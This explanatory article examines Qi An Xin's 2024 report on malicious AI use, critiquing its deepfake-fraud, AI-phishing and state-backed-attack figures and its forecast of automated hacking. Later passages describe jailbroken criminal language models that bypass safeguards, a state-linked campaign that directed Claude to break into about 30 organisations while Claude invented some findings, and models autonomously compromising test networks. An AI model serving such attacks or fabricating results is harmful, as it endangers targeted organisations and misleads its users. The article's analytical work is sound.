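# Qi An Xin's 2024 AI security report and its figures on deepfake fraud and AI-enabled attacks

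## The company, its chairman and what the report says

In early 2024 the Chinese cybersecurity company Qi An Xin, which also spells its name Qianxin, published a report on the malicious use of artificial intelligence (AI). Its subtitle translates as "Imagination and reality: the threat of malicious use of AI". Three claims from the opening summary were widely reported: that deepfake fraud rose by 3,000% in 2023, that AI-based phishing emails rose by 1,000%, and that state-backed hackers had used AI in more than ten attacks. About fifteen magazine pages of cases, judgments and advice follow the summary, and much of that material is more careful than those three claims.

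Qi An Xin sells security products and services to companies and public bodies, and its shares trade in Shanghai. Its products include threat intelligence, meaning information about current attackers and their methods, and software that protects office computers. It also tests carmakers' systems for weaknesses and runs forensic laboratories. In the March 2024 issue of its magazine, Qianxin (2024) names the Bank of Beijing and the carmaker Seres as customers. It also cites a study by the consultancy CCID that put its share of China's threat-intelligence market at 13.6% in 2022, the largest of any firm. The company's work therefore gives it direct knowledge of real attacks and a commercial interest in how dangerous they appear.

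Qi Xiangdong chairs the company. In 2024 he was also a vice-chairman of the All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce and a member of China's national political advisory body, which meets every March alongside the legislature in what the Chinese press calls the Two Sessions. He brought a proposal on "AI + security", also the report's subject, to the 2024 session. On 13 March that year, 93 delegates from the company's 17 Communist Party branches elected a new Party committee, with Qi as its secretary.

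Qi An Xin had released the report by 1 March 2024. On that day the financial news service Gelonghui, in *Qianxin (688561.SH)*, reported the company telling investors that it had "recently released" the document. The magazine reprinted the report in an issue with a print run of 4,500 copies. The editor's letter in that issue dates the release to the Two Sessions, which opened on 4 March, but the letter is dated 1 March and describes an event of 20 March. Another article in the issue, about a product launch on 1 March, calls the report "just released", which fits Gelonghui's account.

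### The three headline claims

In the summary, Qi An Xin writes that in 2023 "AI-based deepfake fraud soared by 3,000%" and "the number of AI-based phishing emails grew by 1,000%". It adds that its threat-intelligence centre had found "several APT groups with state backgrounds" using AI in "more than ten cyberattacks". The summary gives no source for the two percentages beyond the words "data show". Qi An Xin credits the deepfake figure to the British identity-checking firm Onfido much later, under the tenth of twelve threats.

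A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Phishing is the sending of messages that appear to come from a trusted sender in order to obtain passwords, money or access. APT, short for "advanced persistent threat", is the industry's name for a hacking group that works for or with a government over long periods.

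A percentage increase is the difference between the new count and the old one, divided by the old count. If a firm sees 100 fraud attempts one year and 3,100 the next, the increase is 3,000 divided by 100, which is 30, or 3,000%. The new count is 31 times the old one. Similarly, a 1,000% increase means 11 times as many. The OECD's *AI-Driven Deepfake Fraud Surges, Prompting Defensive Innovation* (2023), an entry in a database of AI incidents, gives Onfido's finding both as a 31-fold increase and as 3,000%. The original number of cases can't be worked out from either figure, because a rise from 2 to 62 and a rise from 20,000 to 620,000 are both increases of 3,000%.

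The report contains a second 3,000% figure, which is unrelated to the number of deepfake frauds. It comes from an experiment in DeepPhish, a research project in which the company Cyxtera used AI to write phishing emails. The emails' success rate rose from 0.69% to 20.9%, an increase of about 2,930%, which Qi An Xin rounds up to 3,000%.

### Four fields and twelve threats

After the summary, the report defines AI, lists its benefits and devotes a chapter to its abuse. In that chapter, Qi An Xin says AI can enlarge existing threats by taking over work that used to need time and skill, such as writing convincing phishing emails. It can also create new threats, such as attacks on AI models themselves.

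The report then sorts the dangers into four fields. Cyber threats include phishing and ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Physical threats arise when an attacker interferes with the decisions of AI that controls cars, drones or industrial plant. The political field covers disinformation and forged video, and the military field covers autonomous weapons and AI in command systems. Qi An Xin puts the Pentagon's AI-related cybersecurity investment for the 2024 fiscal year at about 245.7 billion dollars, without giving a source. That figure is hard to believe; the same magazine issue puts the planned 2025 cybersecurity budget of all American civilian agencies at 13 billion dollars.

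The report then describes twelve threats. Most are tagged by field and come with cases from the news or from research. For ten of the twelve, Qi An Xin adds a paragraph headed "imagination", on what AI might make possible, and one headed "reality", on what attackers had achieved by early 2024. Several of the threats involve large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT. These AI systems are trained on text and can write prose and code.

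| Threat | Qi An Xin's "reality" verdict |
|---|---|
| 1. Deepfakes | Attackers already use generative AI for fraud and political ends, more and more actively |
| 2. Criminal language models | Too early to judge; some may be scams |
| 3. Automated attacks | Early stage, mostly demonstrations |
| 4. AI weapons | A growing number of countries are exploring military uses |
| 5. Security flaws in language models themselves | None given |
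| 6. Malicious software | Criminals have surely written parts of programs with ChatGPT; nobody has detected the AI-driven kind that researchers imagined |
| 7. Phishing emails | Some gain in researchers' tests; effect in real attacks still unclear |
| 8. Password guessing | Almost no gain over older tools |
| 9. Breaking CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out programs | GPT-4 has the ability, but OpenAI's restrictions make lasting abuse difficult |
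| 10. Support for social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up secrets or access | Many real cases, especially with forged voices and video |
| 11. Fake content and accounts | None given |
| 12. Attacks on the sensors of cars and drones | Research has proved the weakness; no reports of malicious use |

The "imagination" and "reality" paragraphs differ widely on password guessing. Both discuss PassGAN, a tool built on a generative adversarial network, a pair of AI models in which one produces imitations and the other is trained to tell them from real examples. In 2023 the American start-up Home Security Heroes ran PassGAN on 15.68 million passwords from a 2009 leak. It cracked 51% of common passwords within a minute, 65% within an hour and 81% within a month. These figures don't show what AI added, because there is no result for an ordinary tool on the same passwords. Under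 "imagination", Qi An Xin remarks that such networks seem able to handle a great many things. Under "reality", it compares PassGAN with established programs, which try variations on lists of likely words, and calls the improvement "basically negligible". It suggests that the technique would be better used on something more complex.

The report is nearly as dismissive of criminal language models. Its main examples are WormGPT, which sellers offered on the dark web for 100 euros a month or 550 a year, and FraudGPT, at 200 dollars a month and up to 1,700 a year. Qi An Xin dates WormGPT's appearance to July 2021, which must be a mistake, since it also describes the tool as a substitute for ChatGPT without moral limits, and ChatGPT came out only in late 2022. The "imagination" paragraph makes a comparison with botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals have long rented out to one another.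 OpenAI runs its best models on its own servers and watches for abuse, so criminals might adapt openly available models and rent those out instead.

The "reality" paragraph gives several reasons for doubt. Outsiders didn't know what data or methods the sellers had used, and the underlying models, GPT-J and GPT-3, were old compared with GPT-4. Qi An Xin adds that the sellers are criminals and might be defrauding their own buyers. The report also reproduces a table of six models from China's State Information Center, which raises doubts about one of them, EvilGPT. It may need the buyer's own OpenAI key, and the table's compilers suspect that it merely wraps OpenAI's model in prompts that bypass the safeguards.

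The summary leaves out these doubts. In it, Qi An Xin calls the threat from AI "imminent" and lists criminal language models and automated attacks among the new methods that have "caused serious harm" around the world. In the body of the report, however, it says it is too early to assess criminal language models and describes automated attacks as mostly demonstrations that work unreliably outside the laboratory. Of the ten "reality" verdicts, only those on deepfakes, weapons and social engineering describe activity well under way. The other seven cover things that were unproven, restricted, at an early stage or hardly useful. The body is bolder in one place, where Qi An Xin expects usable, fully automated hacking within a year or two.

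Qi An Xin writes in both the summary and the body that people tend to overestimate an important technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. That would justify pairing cautious verdicts about early 2024 with a warning about the coming decade, but not a summary that describes the harm from criminal language models as already done.

### The advice and where it comes from

In the last chapter, Qi An Xin addresses four groups. It asks the security industry to use red teams widely, meaning people who attack a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. It also asks the industry to report flaws in AI systems confidentially, track real cases of abuse and build tools to counter them.

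The report's most unusual suggestions are for regulators. It suggests that they set up a platform for reporting AI incidents and consider whether researchers should delay or withhold some results, with a risk assessment before publication. It also suggests that they look at "centralised access", where customers use a model on the provider's servers and the provider can spot abuse, although Qi An Xin concedes that this cannot meet every commercial need. Finally, it recommends monitoring where AI hardware, software and data go.

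The chapter advises companies and public bodies to train their staff, install deepfake detectors and stop employees from pasting confidential data into chatbots. It also urges them to buy AI security frameworks, testing tools and assessment services, the kinds of product that Qi An Xin launched on 1 March. For ordinary users, it repeats the usual advice to use strong, separate passwords and two-factor login, update software, make backups, and check the source of a story before passing it on.

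Much of the report's advice to regulators and the industry follows *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), an English-language work that drew on a workshop at Oxford and had 26 authors from universities, OpenAI and other organisations. Under the heading "Exploring Different Openness Models", it lists risk assessment before publication, central access, sharing regimes, and norms from other technologies with both civilian and military uses. Qi An Xin's report lists the same items in the same order, followed by the monitoring of resources, which Brundage and colleagues discuss a little later.

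The wording also matches. Brundage and colleagues write that red teaming "should be a priority of AI developers, especially in critical systems", and the Chinese sentence is close to a translation. An apparent mistranslation is further evidence of borrowing. Brundage and colleagues use "sharing regimes that favor safety and security" to mean arrangements for passing sensitive research only to trusted organisations, but Qi An Xin advises regulators to "create and share" regimes that favour safety and security. The advice chapter does not credit the earlier work.

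Brundage and colleagues proposed these ideas as questions for study. They stressed the benefits of open research and warned against using fears of misuse as an excuse for secrecy when the real motive is commercial. Qi An Xin's report presents the ideas as recommendations and omits both the benefits and the warning.

It is less clear that the report took its four fields from Brundage and colleagues, who have three (digital, physical and political security). They treat autonomous weapons under physical security, so the report's separate military field is an addition. The report does use their distinction between the expansion of existing threats and the introduction of new ones, but it leaves out their third category, a change in the typical character of attacks.

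The three fields could also have reached Qi An Xin through a United Nations study. *Algorithms and Terrorism* (2021), by the UN's crime research institute (UNICRI) and its counter-terrorism centre (UNCCT), groups threats as cyber, physical and political, and says that it took these categories from existing literature. It has sections on malware, password guessing, CAPTCHA breaking and online social engineering, all among Qi An Xin's twelve, and a chapter called "Fact or science fiction?". Both documents also cite, in nearly the same words, an MIT Technology Review Insights survey of 301 business leaders and academics, whose greatest worry about AI was that it would fall into the wrong hands. The UN study dates the survey to August 2020, but Qi An Xin gives no date, so a reader in 2024 could easily take it for a reaction to ChatGPT, which appeared more than two years after the survey.

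## The 3,000% rise in deepfake fraud

Onfido, the source of the 3,000% figure, checks identities online for banks and other businesses. A person opening an account photographs an identity document and takes a selfie or a short video, and Onfido's software looks for signs that either is fake. On 15 November 2023, Onfido (2023) announced that deepfakes had increased 31-fold in a year. At the same time, it released its *Identity Fraud Report 2024* and launched a "Fraud Lab" to train its detectors. The American security company Entrust bought Onfido in April 2024.

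Qi An Xin drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from the figure than Onfido did. Its report credits Onfido, which the Chinese press coverage does not, but adds that face recognition "faces a crisis of collapse". Onfido reported that the attack rate was still three times as high for document-only checks as for biometric checks, which examine a person's face. Onfido sells biometric checks, so it had reason to be reassuring, but nothing in its data points to a collapse.

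### What Onfido counted

Onfido used checks it carried out for more than 1,000 clients between 1 September 2022 and 1 September 2023. It adjusted the data for the mix of clients and industries but doesn't explain how. The adjustment should keep one large new customer from distorting the trend. In a footnote, Onfido describes the 31-fold rise as a comparison between 2022 and 2023 but doesn't say which months each covers, so "2023" may well mean the year to 1 September.

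The 3,000% rise is in deepfake attempts. The web page for Entrust's *Identity Fraud Report 2024* describes an increase in "deepfake attempts between 2022 and 2023", which the download page shortens to a "3,000% increase in deepfakes". A later Entrust blog post gives 3,100%, probably because someone turned "31 times as many" into a percentage without subtracting the original count. Qi An Xin writes of "deepfake fraud", and an AI-generated entry in the OECD database says the attacks caused "significant financial and identity-related harm". Onfido's number can't support that, because it covers fakes the company caught, most of which presumably failed, and leaves out any it missed.

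The number of fakes caught also rises when detection improves. Onfido credits its new lab with helping to raise detection rates for biometric fraud ninefold in six months, which probably overlap with the period the report covers. Onfido doesn't say how much of the 31-fold rise came from better detection rather than more attempts.

It is also unclear what Onfido classed as a deepfake. According to TNW's *Deepfake fraud attempts are up 3000% in 2023* (2023), the most common examples came from face-swapping apps, the simplest of which paste one face crudely over another to make a "cheapfake". In *Protecting digital integrity in the age of deepfakes and identity fraud*, Vincent Guillevic, who ran Onfido's Fraud Lab, describes cheapfakes as far less sophisticated than a typical deepfake and includes cropped images and altered captions among them. It is not clear from either source whether the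 31-fold figure includes cheapfakes.

The starting year raises a similar problem. Onfido's *Identity Fraud Report 2023*, which mostly covers October 2021 to October 2022, lists six types of biometric fraud: a photo on a screen, a printed image, the photo on an identity document, a flat mask, a three-dimensional mask and a video on a screen. Deepfakes are not on the list, and Onfido could have recorded a deepfake played on a screen as a "video on screen". If Onfido began to label deepfakes separately only later, the starting count depends on how thoroughly its staff went back through old cases. The company had already encountered deepfakes by then, as Koch (2025), in *Identity in the Age of Deepfakes*, dates its first one to 2021 and calls it "deepfake patient 0".

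Qi An Xin follows the Onfido figure with a warning about "injection attacks", in which a fraudster feeds an image or video into the identity check in place of the camera's picture, so that the software treats prepared material as a live person. The injected material need not be a deepfake. According to Entrust's *The Professionalization of Fraud*, which covers the year to August 2026, a significant share of it is genuine, such as stolen photos and videos of real people. A fraudster can also use a deepfake without injection, by holding it up to an ordinary camera. In 2023, videos played on a screen accounted for over 80% of attacks on Onfido's "liveness" checks, which test whether a real person is present. Injection became a larger problem later, and Entrust reports that such attacks grew by 224% in its 2026 reporting year.

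### The low starting point

Onfido's announcement doesn't give the number of deepfakes for either year, but it does give the change in the overall rate of biometric fraud, which doubled over the same period. On the same number of checks, 100 fraud attempts in 2022 would become 200 in 2023. If seven of the first 100 had been deepfakes, a 31-fold rise would have produced 217, more than the total. Deepfakes therefore made up at most about 6% of biometric fraud in 2022, and possibly far less, assuming that Onfido calculated both figures on the same basis.

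Biometric fraud was itself uncommon. Onfido's report on the earlier year gives two average rates for it, 1.15% and 0.2%. Even at the higher rate, deepfakes would have appeared in fewer than one check in a thousand.

Deepfakes can still be rare after a 3,000% rise. If a hypothetical firm found 10 deepfakes in a million checks one year and 310 in a million the next, the increase would be 3,000%, but only about one in 3,200 checks would involve a deepfake.

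Three persistent criminals could have produced that whole increase. Entrust's *The Role of AI in Detecting Deepfake Fraud* (2023) reports that a small number of fraudsters made most of the deepfake attacks that Onfido saw, and that a single one would submit tens or hundreds of fake identities in a short time. Security SA's *Global Identity Fraud Report revealing eight-month 'mega-attack'* (2024) describes an extreme case involving forged documents, found by another identity-checking firm, AU10TIX. Organised criminals made 22,080 attempts to open accounts between May and December 2023, all with AI-generated variations of one passport. A campaign like that can multiply a firm's count of fraud attempts several times over even if the number of fraudsters stays the same.

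Onfido's figure is good evidence that deepfake attempts rose quickly from a low level among its clients. It can't show how common deepfake fraud was in the population, and Onfido cautioned in the earlier report that its data "might not always mirror wider market trends". It also doesn't measure losses. The only sum of money in the announcement is an estimate that Onfido had prevented 3.9 billion dollars of fraud of all kinds. The announcement has no separate figure for China.

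### Why the rise still mattered

A rise from a low starting point can still be important. Koch, who leads the Onfido AI team at Entrust, explains that fraudsters try a new method on a small scale before using it widely. A firm that waits for large numbers of attempts will therefore respond late. After seeing that first case in 2021, two years before attempts rose sharply, Onfido built its main face-checking product with deepfakes in mind.

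Entrust's *Deepfake Attacks Strike Every Five Minutes* (2024) reported an average of one deepfake attack every five minutes in the year to August 2024, or about 105,000 in total. Infosecurity Magazine's *One Deepfake Digital Identity Attack Strikes Every Five Minutes* reported that deepfakes made up 24% of fraudulent attempts to pass face checks that ask the user to move, and 5% of fraudulent attempts to pass simpler selfie checks. Within a year of Onfido's announcement, deepfakes had become a routine part of attacks on the stronger kind of face check.

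Koch nevertheless argues against talk of a "fraud apocalypse", because AI-made images often look too perfect and leave small traces that a trained detector can pick up. Koch adds that fraudsters can see what to improve when a clumsy forgery fails, but have little idea what to change when a very realistic deepfake fails. The argument is reasonable, but it comes from a company that sells the detectors and applies only where a detector is in use.

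The best-known loss to a deepfake involved no identity check, so a count like Onfido's would not have included it. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, was tricked by a video call with deepfakes of the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totalling 200 million Hong Kong dollars, about 25 million US dollars. Hong Kong police made the case public that February, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim. The 3,000% figure could greatly overstate the threat to account opening and still miss the most expensive kind of deepfake fraud.

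Qi An Xin's main example of such a loss is older and about a hundredth as large. In 2019, criminals called the head of a British energy company, imitating the voice of its parent company's chief executive, and he transferred roughly $240,000 to a Hungarian account.

The report's broader figures are weaker evidence than that case. Qi An Xin puts American losses to impostor scams in 2022 at 2.6 billion dollars, but that total covers all impostor scams, most of which need no AI. It also cites a report by the security company McAfee in which about 25% of people said they had experienced an AI voice scam and 77% of the targets said they had lost money. Respondents can't easily know whether the voice they heard was artificial.

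### Other measurements

Sumsub, another identity-checking company, measured a much smaller rise for the same year, which Infosecurity Magazine gives as tenfold, or 900%. Biometric Update's *Deepfakes, ATO now entrenched as top ID fraud trends* describes the two companies' observations as aligned, and they do agree on the direction. iProov (2024), which also sells face checks, reported that face swaps had become attackers' preferred form of deepfake. But Onfido's multiple is three times Sumsub's. The two firms have different customers and detectors, and each started from a count small enough for a few busy fraudsters to make a large difference. Their agreement on the direction is therefore more trustworthy than either multiple.

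Sumsub reported a further fourfold rise for 2024. Carrier Management (2024) puts deepfakes at 7% of the identity fraud attempts in Sumsub's data, behind forged documents (50%), disputed card payments (15%) and takeovers of existing accounts (12%). Sumsub's 7% is a share of all kinds of fraud, while Entrust's 24% is a share of attempts to pass one kind of face check, so the two figures are compatible. Ordinary forgery was still far more common than deepfakes in both companies' data, and traditional document fraud was again the largest category in Entrust's 2026 figures.

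Entrust's later figures also show how much a percentage increase depends on the year used for comparison. In the year to August 2026, the company detected a deepfake every three minutes on average, or about 175,000, which it reports as a rise of 165% on the year before. That implies about 66,000 the year before, well below the roughly 105,000 in 2024. Rounding can't explain so large a drop, but a change in Entrust's customers or methods might. Measured from 2024, the increase was only about two-thirds.

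In the same report, deepfake attacks rose by 462% in Europe and by 2,200% in the Americas, compared with 165% worldwide. These figures are compatible because the Americas started with a small share of attacks. Europe had the most attacks in 2026, so the Americas had at most half of the world total that year and, given their 23-fold rise, at most about 6% the year before. Attacks in Asia-Pacific, the third region in Entrust's data, must have grown much more slowly than in the other two regions, or fallen.

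In August 2023, China's Ministry of Public Security announced that police had solved 79 cases involving AI face-swapping and arrested 515 suspects. These figures are for China and cover crimes that police investigated, whereas the companies count suspicious checks. They leave out cases that victims didn't report or police didn't solve, and one case may have had many victims. A single total can't show a trend, so it neither confirms nor refutes a 3,000% rise.

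People still cite large percentages for deepfake fraud. In July 2026 Ashwini Karandikar of the consultancy Oliver Wyman told a banking and insurance conference in Singapore that deepfake scams had increased "more than 2,000 per cent in the past 3 years". Cyber Daily's *Deepfake scams increase 2,000% in last 3 years* (2026) gives no source, starting number or definition of a deepfake scam. The article describes criminals who impersonate people and websites to win a victim's trust, which is different from trying to pass an identity check.

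The 2,000% increase describes slower growth than Onfido's figure, but it could represent more additional deepfakes because it starts from a higher base. It means 21 times as many scams over three years, or growth of about 2.8 times a year if spread evenly, against Onfido's 31 times in one year. The three years begin in mid-2023, roughly where Onfido's comparison ends, and by then deepfakes were no longer so rare. In the invented example, the firm had reached 310 deepfakes per million checks, so a further 2,000% rise would take it to 6,510. That would add 6,200 deepfakes per million checks, compared with 300 from the earlier rise.

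## AI phishing, state-backed attacks and the forecast of automated hacking

The 1,000% rise in AI-based phishing emails is even less well supported than the deepfake figure. Qi An Xin gives the number once, in the summary. In the chapter on phishing, it relies instead on Cyxtera's DeepPhish experiment and concludes that the effect of AI in real phishing attacks is still unclear.

### Where the 1,000% probably came from

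The 1,000% figure in Qi An Xin's report probably came from SlashNext, an American company that sold protection against phishing. On 30 October 2023, SlashNext (2023) announced that malicious phishing emails had risen by 1,265% and credential phishing, which aims to steal passwords, by 967%. Its data ran from the fourth quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2023, which included most of the first year after ChatGPT's release. On the same day, Security Magazine's *Report shows 1265% increase in phishing emails since ChatGPT launched* (2023) shortened the first figure to "more than 1,000%". Qi An Xin's report followed four months later. The timing, the size and the link to AI all fit, and a writer could have rounded either SlashNext figure to 1,000%, but no known document connects the two companies' numbers.

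If the figure did come from SlashNext, Qi An Xin changed its meaning. SlashNext counted all the malicious phishing emails it detected, whether a person or a program had written them, and said ChatGPT and criminal AI services had contributed significantly to the growth. Qi An Xin writes of growth in "AI-based phishing emails", as if the figure covered only emails made with AI.

SlashNext's figure is also weak evidence about phishing in general. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on SlashNext's 2023 report on phishing* (2023) points out that SlashNext reported an average of 31,000 attacks a day but not how many emails it had examined. A company that wins customers or scans more of their mail will find more phishing even if phishing has not become more common.

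SlashNext later reported that malicious emails had risen 341% in the six months to spring 2024 and 856% in twelve months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Generative AI services have driven a huge surge in phishing attacks* (2024). If SlashNext was counting the same thing throughout, the 1,265% rise followed by the 341% rise would mean about 60 times as many malicious emails in spring 2024 as in late 2022.

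Other counts show much smaller increases. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, recorded more than 4.7 million phishing attacks in 2022 and almost five million in 2023, a rise of about 6%. Hong Kong's computer emergency response centre reported a 27% rise in phishing incidents in 2023. The security company Trend Micro blocked nearly 57 million high-risk emails in 2024, up 27% from just over 45 million in 2023, according to its *Email Threat Landscape Report*. Trend Micro says better detection may account for some of that rise.

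These counts aren't strictly comparable. The Anti-Phishing Working Group counts phishing websites, and criminals can send any number of emails that link to one site, so the number of emails could have grown by more than 6%. Even so, a nearly 14-fold rise in phishing email worldwide should have noticeably raised the other counts, so much of SlashNext's increase probably came from changes in its own customers, coverage or detection.

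### Recognising an AI-written email

A 1,000% rise in AI-written phishing is still possible, even if phishing as a whole grew slowly. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so criminals can't have sent many AI-written emails that year, and almost any use of the new tools in 2023 would have produced a very large percentage increase. But nobody could have measured the increase without a reliable way to tell which emails AI had written.

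*Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), which used Reddit data to analyze text-message scams, found that scams asking the victim to reply, such as romance and "wrong number" messages, rose sharply between 2022 and 2023. The rise coincided with the spread of ChatGPT and similar tools. However, a short, fluent message gives few clues to whether a person or an AI wrote it. The researchers couldn't tell the two apart, and they declined to estimate how much AI had contributed to the rise.

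Estimating the AI-written share of a large collection of emails is easier than judging whether a single email is AI-written. In 2025 the security company Barracuda and researchers at Columbia University trained a detector on the assumption that people had written the emails sent before ChatGPT's release. By April 2025 it classed 51% of spam as AI-written, but only 14% of emails in which a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment. Most spam is not phishing, and this kind of detector can mistake polished human writing for AI output. Still, Barracuda measured AI authorship, whereas SlashNext's 1,265% figure does not.

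### Whether AI-written emails work better

The number of AI-written emails matters less if people ignore them. In two controlled trials, researchers sent phishing emails to volunteers and recorded how many clicked a link. The first, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), compared GPT-written emails with ones people wrote using a set of rules called the V-Triad. In the second, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested an AI tool that looked up each volunteer online and then wrote a personal message.

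| Type of email | Share who clicked, 2024 trial (112 people) | Share who clicked, 2026 trial (101 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic phishing | 19–28% | 12% |
| Human-written | 69–79% | 54% |
| AI-written | 30–44% | 54% |
| AI with human help | 43–81% | 56% |

In the earlier trial, AI did better than generic phishing but much worse than skilled people, whereas in the later one it matched them. Each group in the 2026 trial had only about 25 people, so one person's click would change a group's rate by about 4 percentage points, more than the gap between 54% and 56%. The volunteers came mostly from universities, had told the researchers their affiliation and field, and were expecting "targeted marketing emails", so their click rates may not hold for a company's staff.

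The jump from 12% to 54% also doesn't measure what AI adds, because human experts reached 54% with personalized messages too. AI mainly made such messages cheaper to produce. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. They mainly used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 models that are far weaker than those of late 2026. They also found that Claude could help defenders, as it classified 381 emails with 97.25% accuracy and no false alarms.

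Hoxhunt, which trains companies' staff with simulated phishing, observed a similar change. Its *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) reports that AI was 31% less effective than the company's human testers in 2023 and 10% less effective in November 2024, but 24% more effective in March 2025. Hoxhunt has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but it had the same reason in 2023, when it found AI less effective than its testers. Qi An Xin's cautious verdict on phishing was therefore reasonable in early 2024 but out of date about a year later.

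### What DeepPhish measured

Qi An Xin describes DeepPhish as a model that learned the style and grammar of legitimate emails and wrote phishing emails that deceived victims more easily. *DeepPhish Simulating Malicious AI*, a set of slides by Correa Bahnsen, shows that the experiment dealt with the web addresses of phishing pages and whether Cyxtera's own software would recognise them as malicious. It involved no emails or victims.

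Alejandro Correa Bahnsen, who led Cyxtera's AI research, presented the work at the Black Hat Europe security conference in 2018. The team started with about 1.1 million confirmed phishing addresses from PhishTank, a public database, and picked out two sets, each apparently the work of one criminal or gang. It ran both sets through Cyxtera's AI detector. The team then trained a neural network on the addresses that had been effective. The network generated new addresses one character at a time, and the team combined them with the names of websites the criminals had already hacked.

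The rise Qi An Xin cites, from 0.69% to 20.9%, was in the first gang's success rate, which became about 30 times as high. Qi An Xin leaves out the second gang's result, a rise from 4.91% to 36.28%, or about seven times the old rate. The 3,000% figure circulated long before Qi An Xin's report. SecurityWeek's *DeepPhish Project Shows Malicious AI is Not as Dangerous as Feared*, written during the conference, used it to describe the gang's effectiveness "at defeating current defenses".

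The 30-fold rise also starts from a very small number. The first gang's set contained 1,009 addresses, and the detector missed 0.69% of them, or seven. If it had missed fourteen, the same final result would have been a 15-fold rise.

The test involved no human readers, so it doesn't show whether an address that gets past the detector would also fool a person. In one sample on the slides, the Portuguese "menu-opcoes" (options menu) becomes "nenu-opcines", which a careful reader might find more suspicious than the original.

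Qi An Xin also omits the end of the experiment. SecurityWeek reports that a second Cyxtera team retrained the detector to account for DeepPhish, which reduced the attack's success. Correa Bahnsen concluded that anti-phishing technology with AI "will always come out on top". One experiment inside a company that sells such technology can't support so broad a claim, but it does show that the 20.9% was a temporary result against a detector that had not yet been retrained.

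### More than ten state-backed attacks

Qi An Xin's claim that state-backed groups had used AI in more than ten attacks comes from its own threat-intelligence centre. This is the only headline figure for which the company claims first-hand knowledge. It investigates intrusions at Chinese organisations and receives alerts from its products, so it could well have seen attacks that nobody else reported. But the report doesn't list the attacks, date them, name the groups or explain what counts as using AI. The figure could include both a phishing email translated with a chatbot and a break-in where AI chose the next step.

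The closest thing to supporting evidence is in the chapter on malicious software, which summarises a February 2024 announcement by Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Qi An Xin, several state-level attackers were "exploring and testing" AI, using language models for basic programming, help with technical problems and work on the malicious code that an attack delivers.

Microsoft and OpenAI had named five groups, two of which they linked to China and one each to Russia, Iran and North Korea. Qi An Xin names neither the groups nor the countries, so a Chinese reader doesn't learn that two of the groups were allegedly Chinese. The omission may reflect the company's usual practice as much as tact, since its threat reports often place a foreign group in a region, such as "East Asia", without naming the state behind it.

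Qi An Xin's report also leaves out Microsoft's statement that its work with OpenAI had not identified significant attacks using the language models they were monitoring. The accounts OpenAI closed had been used mostly for research, translation, fixing code and drafting text. The announcement is good evidence that state-backed hackers were trying out AI by early 2024, but it can't be the basis for "more than ten cyberattacks" because it describes five groups' use of chatbots and doesn't count attacks.

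Qi An Xin's later work makes the figure look more doubtful. The company's *网络安全威胁 2024 年度报告* ("2024 annual report on cybersecurity threats") runs to more than a hundred pages and draws on 279 public reports about advanced attackers, as well as the company's own investigations. Its closing chapter has a short section on AI, under a title about AI beginning to show its edge in cyber threats. Neither that chapter nor the opening summary includes a figure for AI-aided attacks by state-backed groups, although the company had published one the year before.

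The individual cases in the review are tentative:

- A group that Qi An Xin calls UTG-Q-015 broke into Chinese technology forums and government websites. Some of its programs contained neat Chinese comments, from which Qi An Xin infers that the attackers had probably used a language model, perhaps to disguise where they came from. The company had not tied the group to a particular organisation or state.
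- Lazarus, which Western governments link to North Korea, advertised a fake tank game to lure owners of cryptocurrency. The posters came either from generative AI or from a graphic designer.
- A group called Storm-1679 spread AI-made videos to discredit the 2024 Paris Olympics. That was disinformation rather than a break-in.
- The security company KnowBe4 reported that an attacker had used an AI-enhanced photograph and a stolen identity to get a job and attack the employer from inside.

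In all of these cases AI helped with a familiar task, such as writing a script or making a picture. Cisco Talos' *Year in Review AI based threats* similarly concludes that 2024 "wasn't the year that AI rewrote the cybercrime playbook", although AI made some old tricks more effective. The figure of "more than ten" may well be accurate if it includes any use of a chatbot during an attack, but there is no public evidence that AI played an important part in ten state-backed attacks by early 2024.

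### The forecast of automated hacking

Qi An Xin's forecast about automated attacks has held up much better than its statistics. The company expected fully automated hacking to become usable within one or two years, a period that ended between about March 2025 and March 2026. It expected such systems to be built on agents, which are programs that let a language model plan and carry out a series of steps.

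The prediction had some basis in research. In February 2024, computer scientists at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign showed that language-model agents could break into flawed websites without human guidance and without knowing the flaw beforehand. Qi An Xin cites that work, along with two automated testing tools from 2017 and 2018 that predate modern language models. Breaking into a whole company network was still much harder than breaking into one vulnerable website.

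The first major real case came within the forecast period. In November 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, described an espionage campaign that it had detected that September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers directed Claude at about 30 organisations and succeeded against a small number. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work. People still chose the targets and made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign. Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented findings, so the attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic regarded as an obstacle to full automation.

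In April 2026, just after the two years were up, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack was fully automated. Eight months later, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a much harder test, in which the two OpenAI models compromised a network with stronger security controls in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

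Zero Energy is a more convincing test than many earlier ones because its designers did not plant a way in. A typical hacking exercise has a hidden solution for the player to find. In Zero Energy, the models had to find routes the institute had not intended, and they did so without human help. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about 50 dollars in computing.

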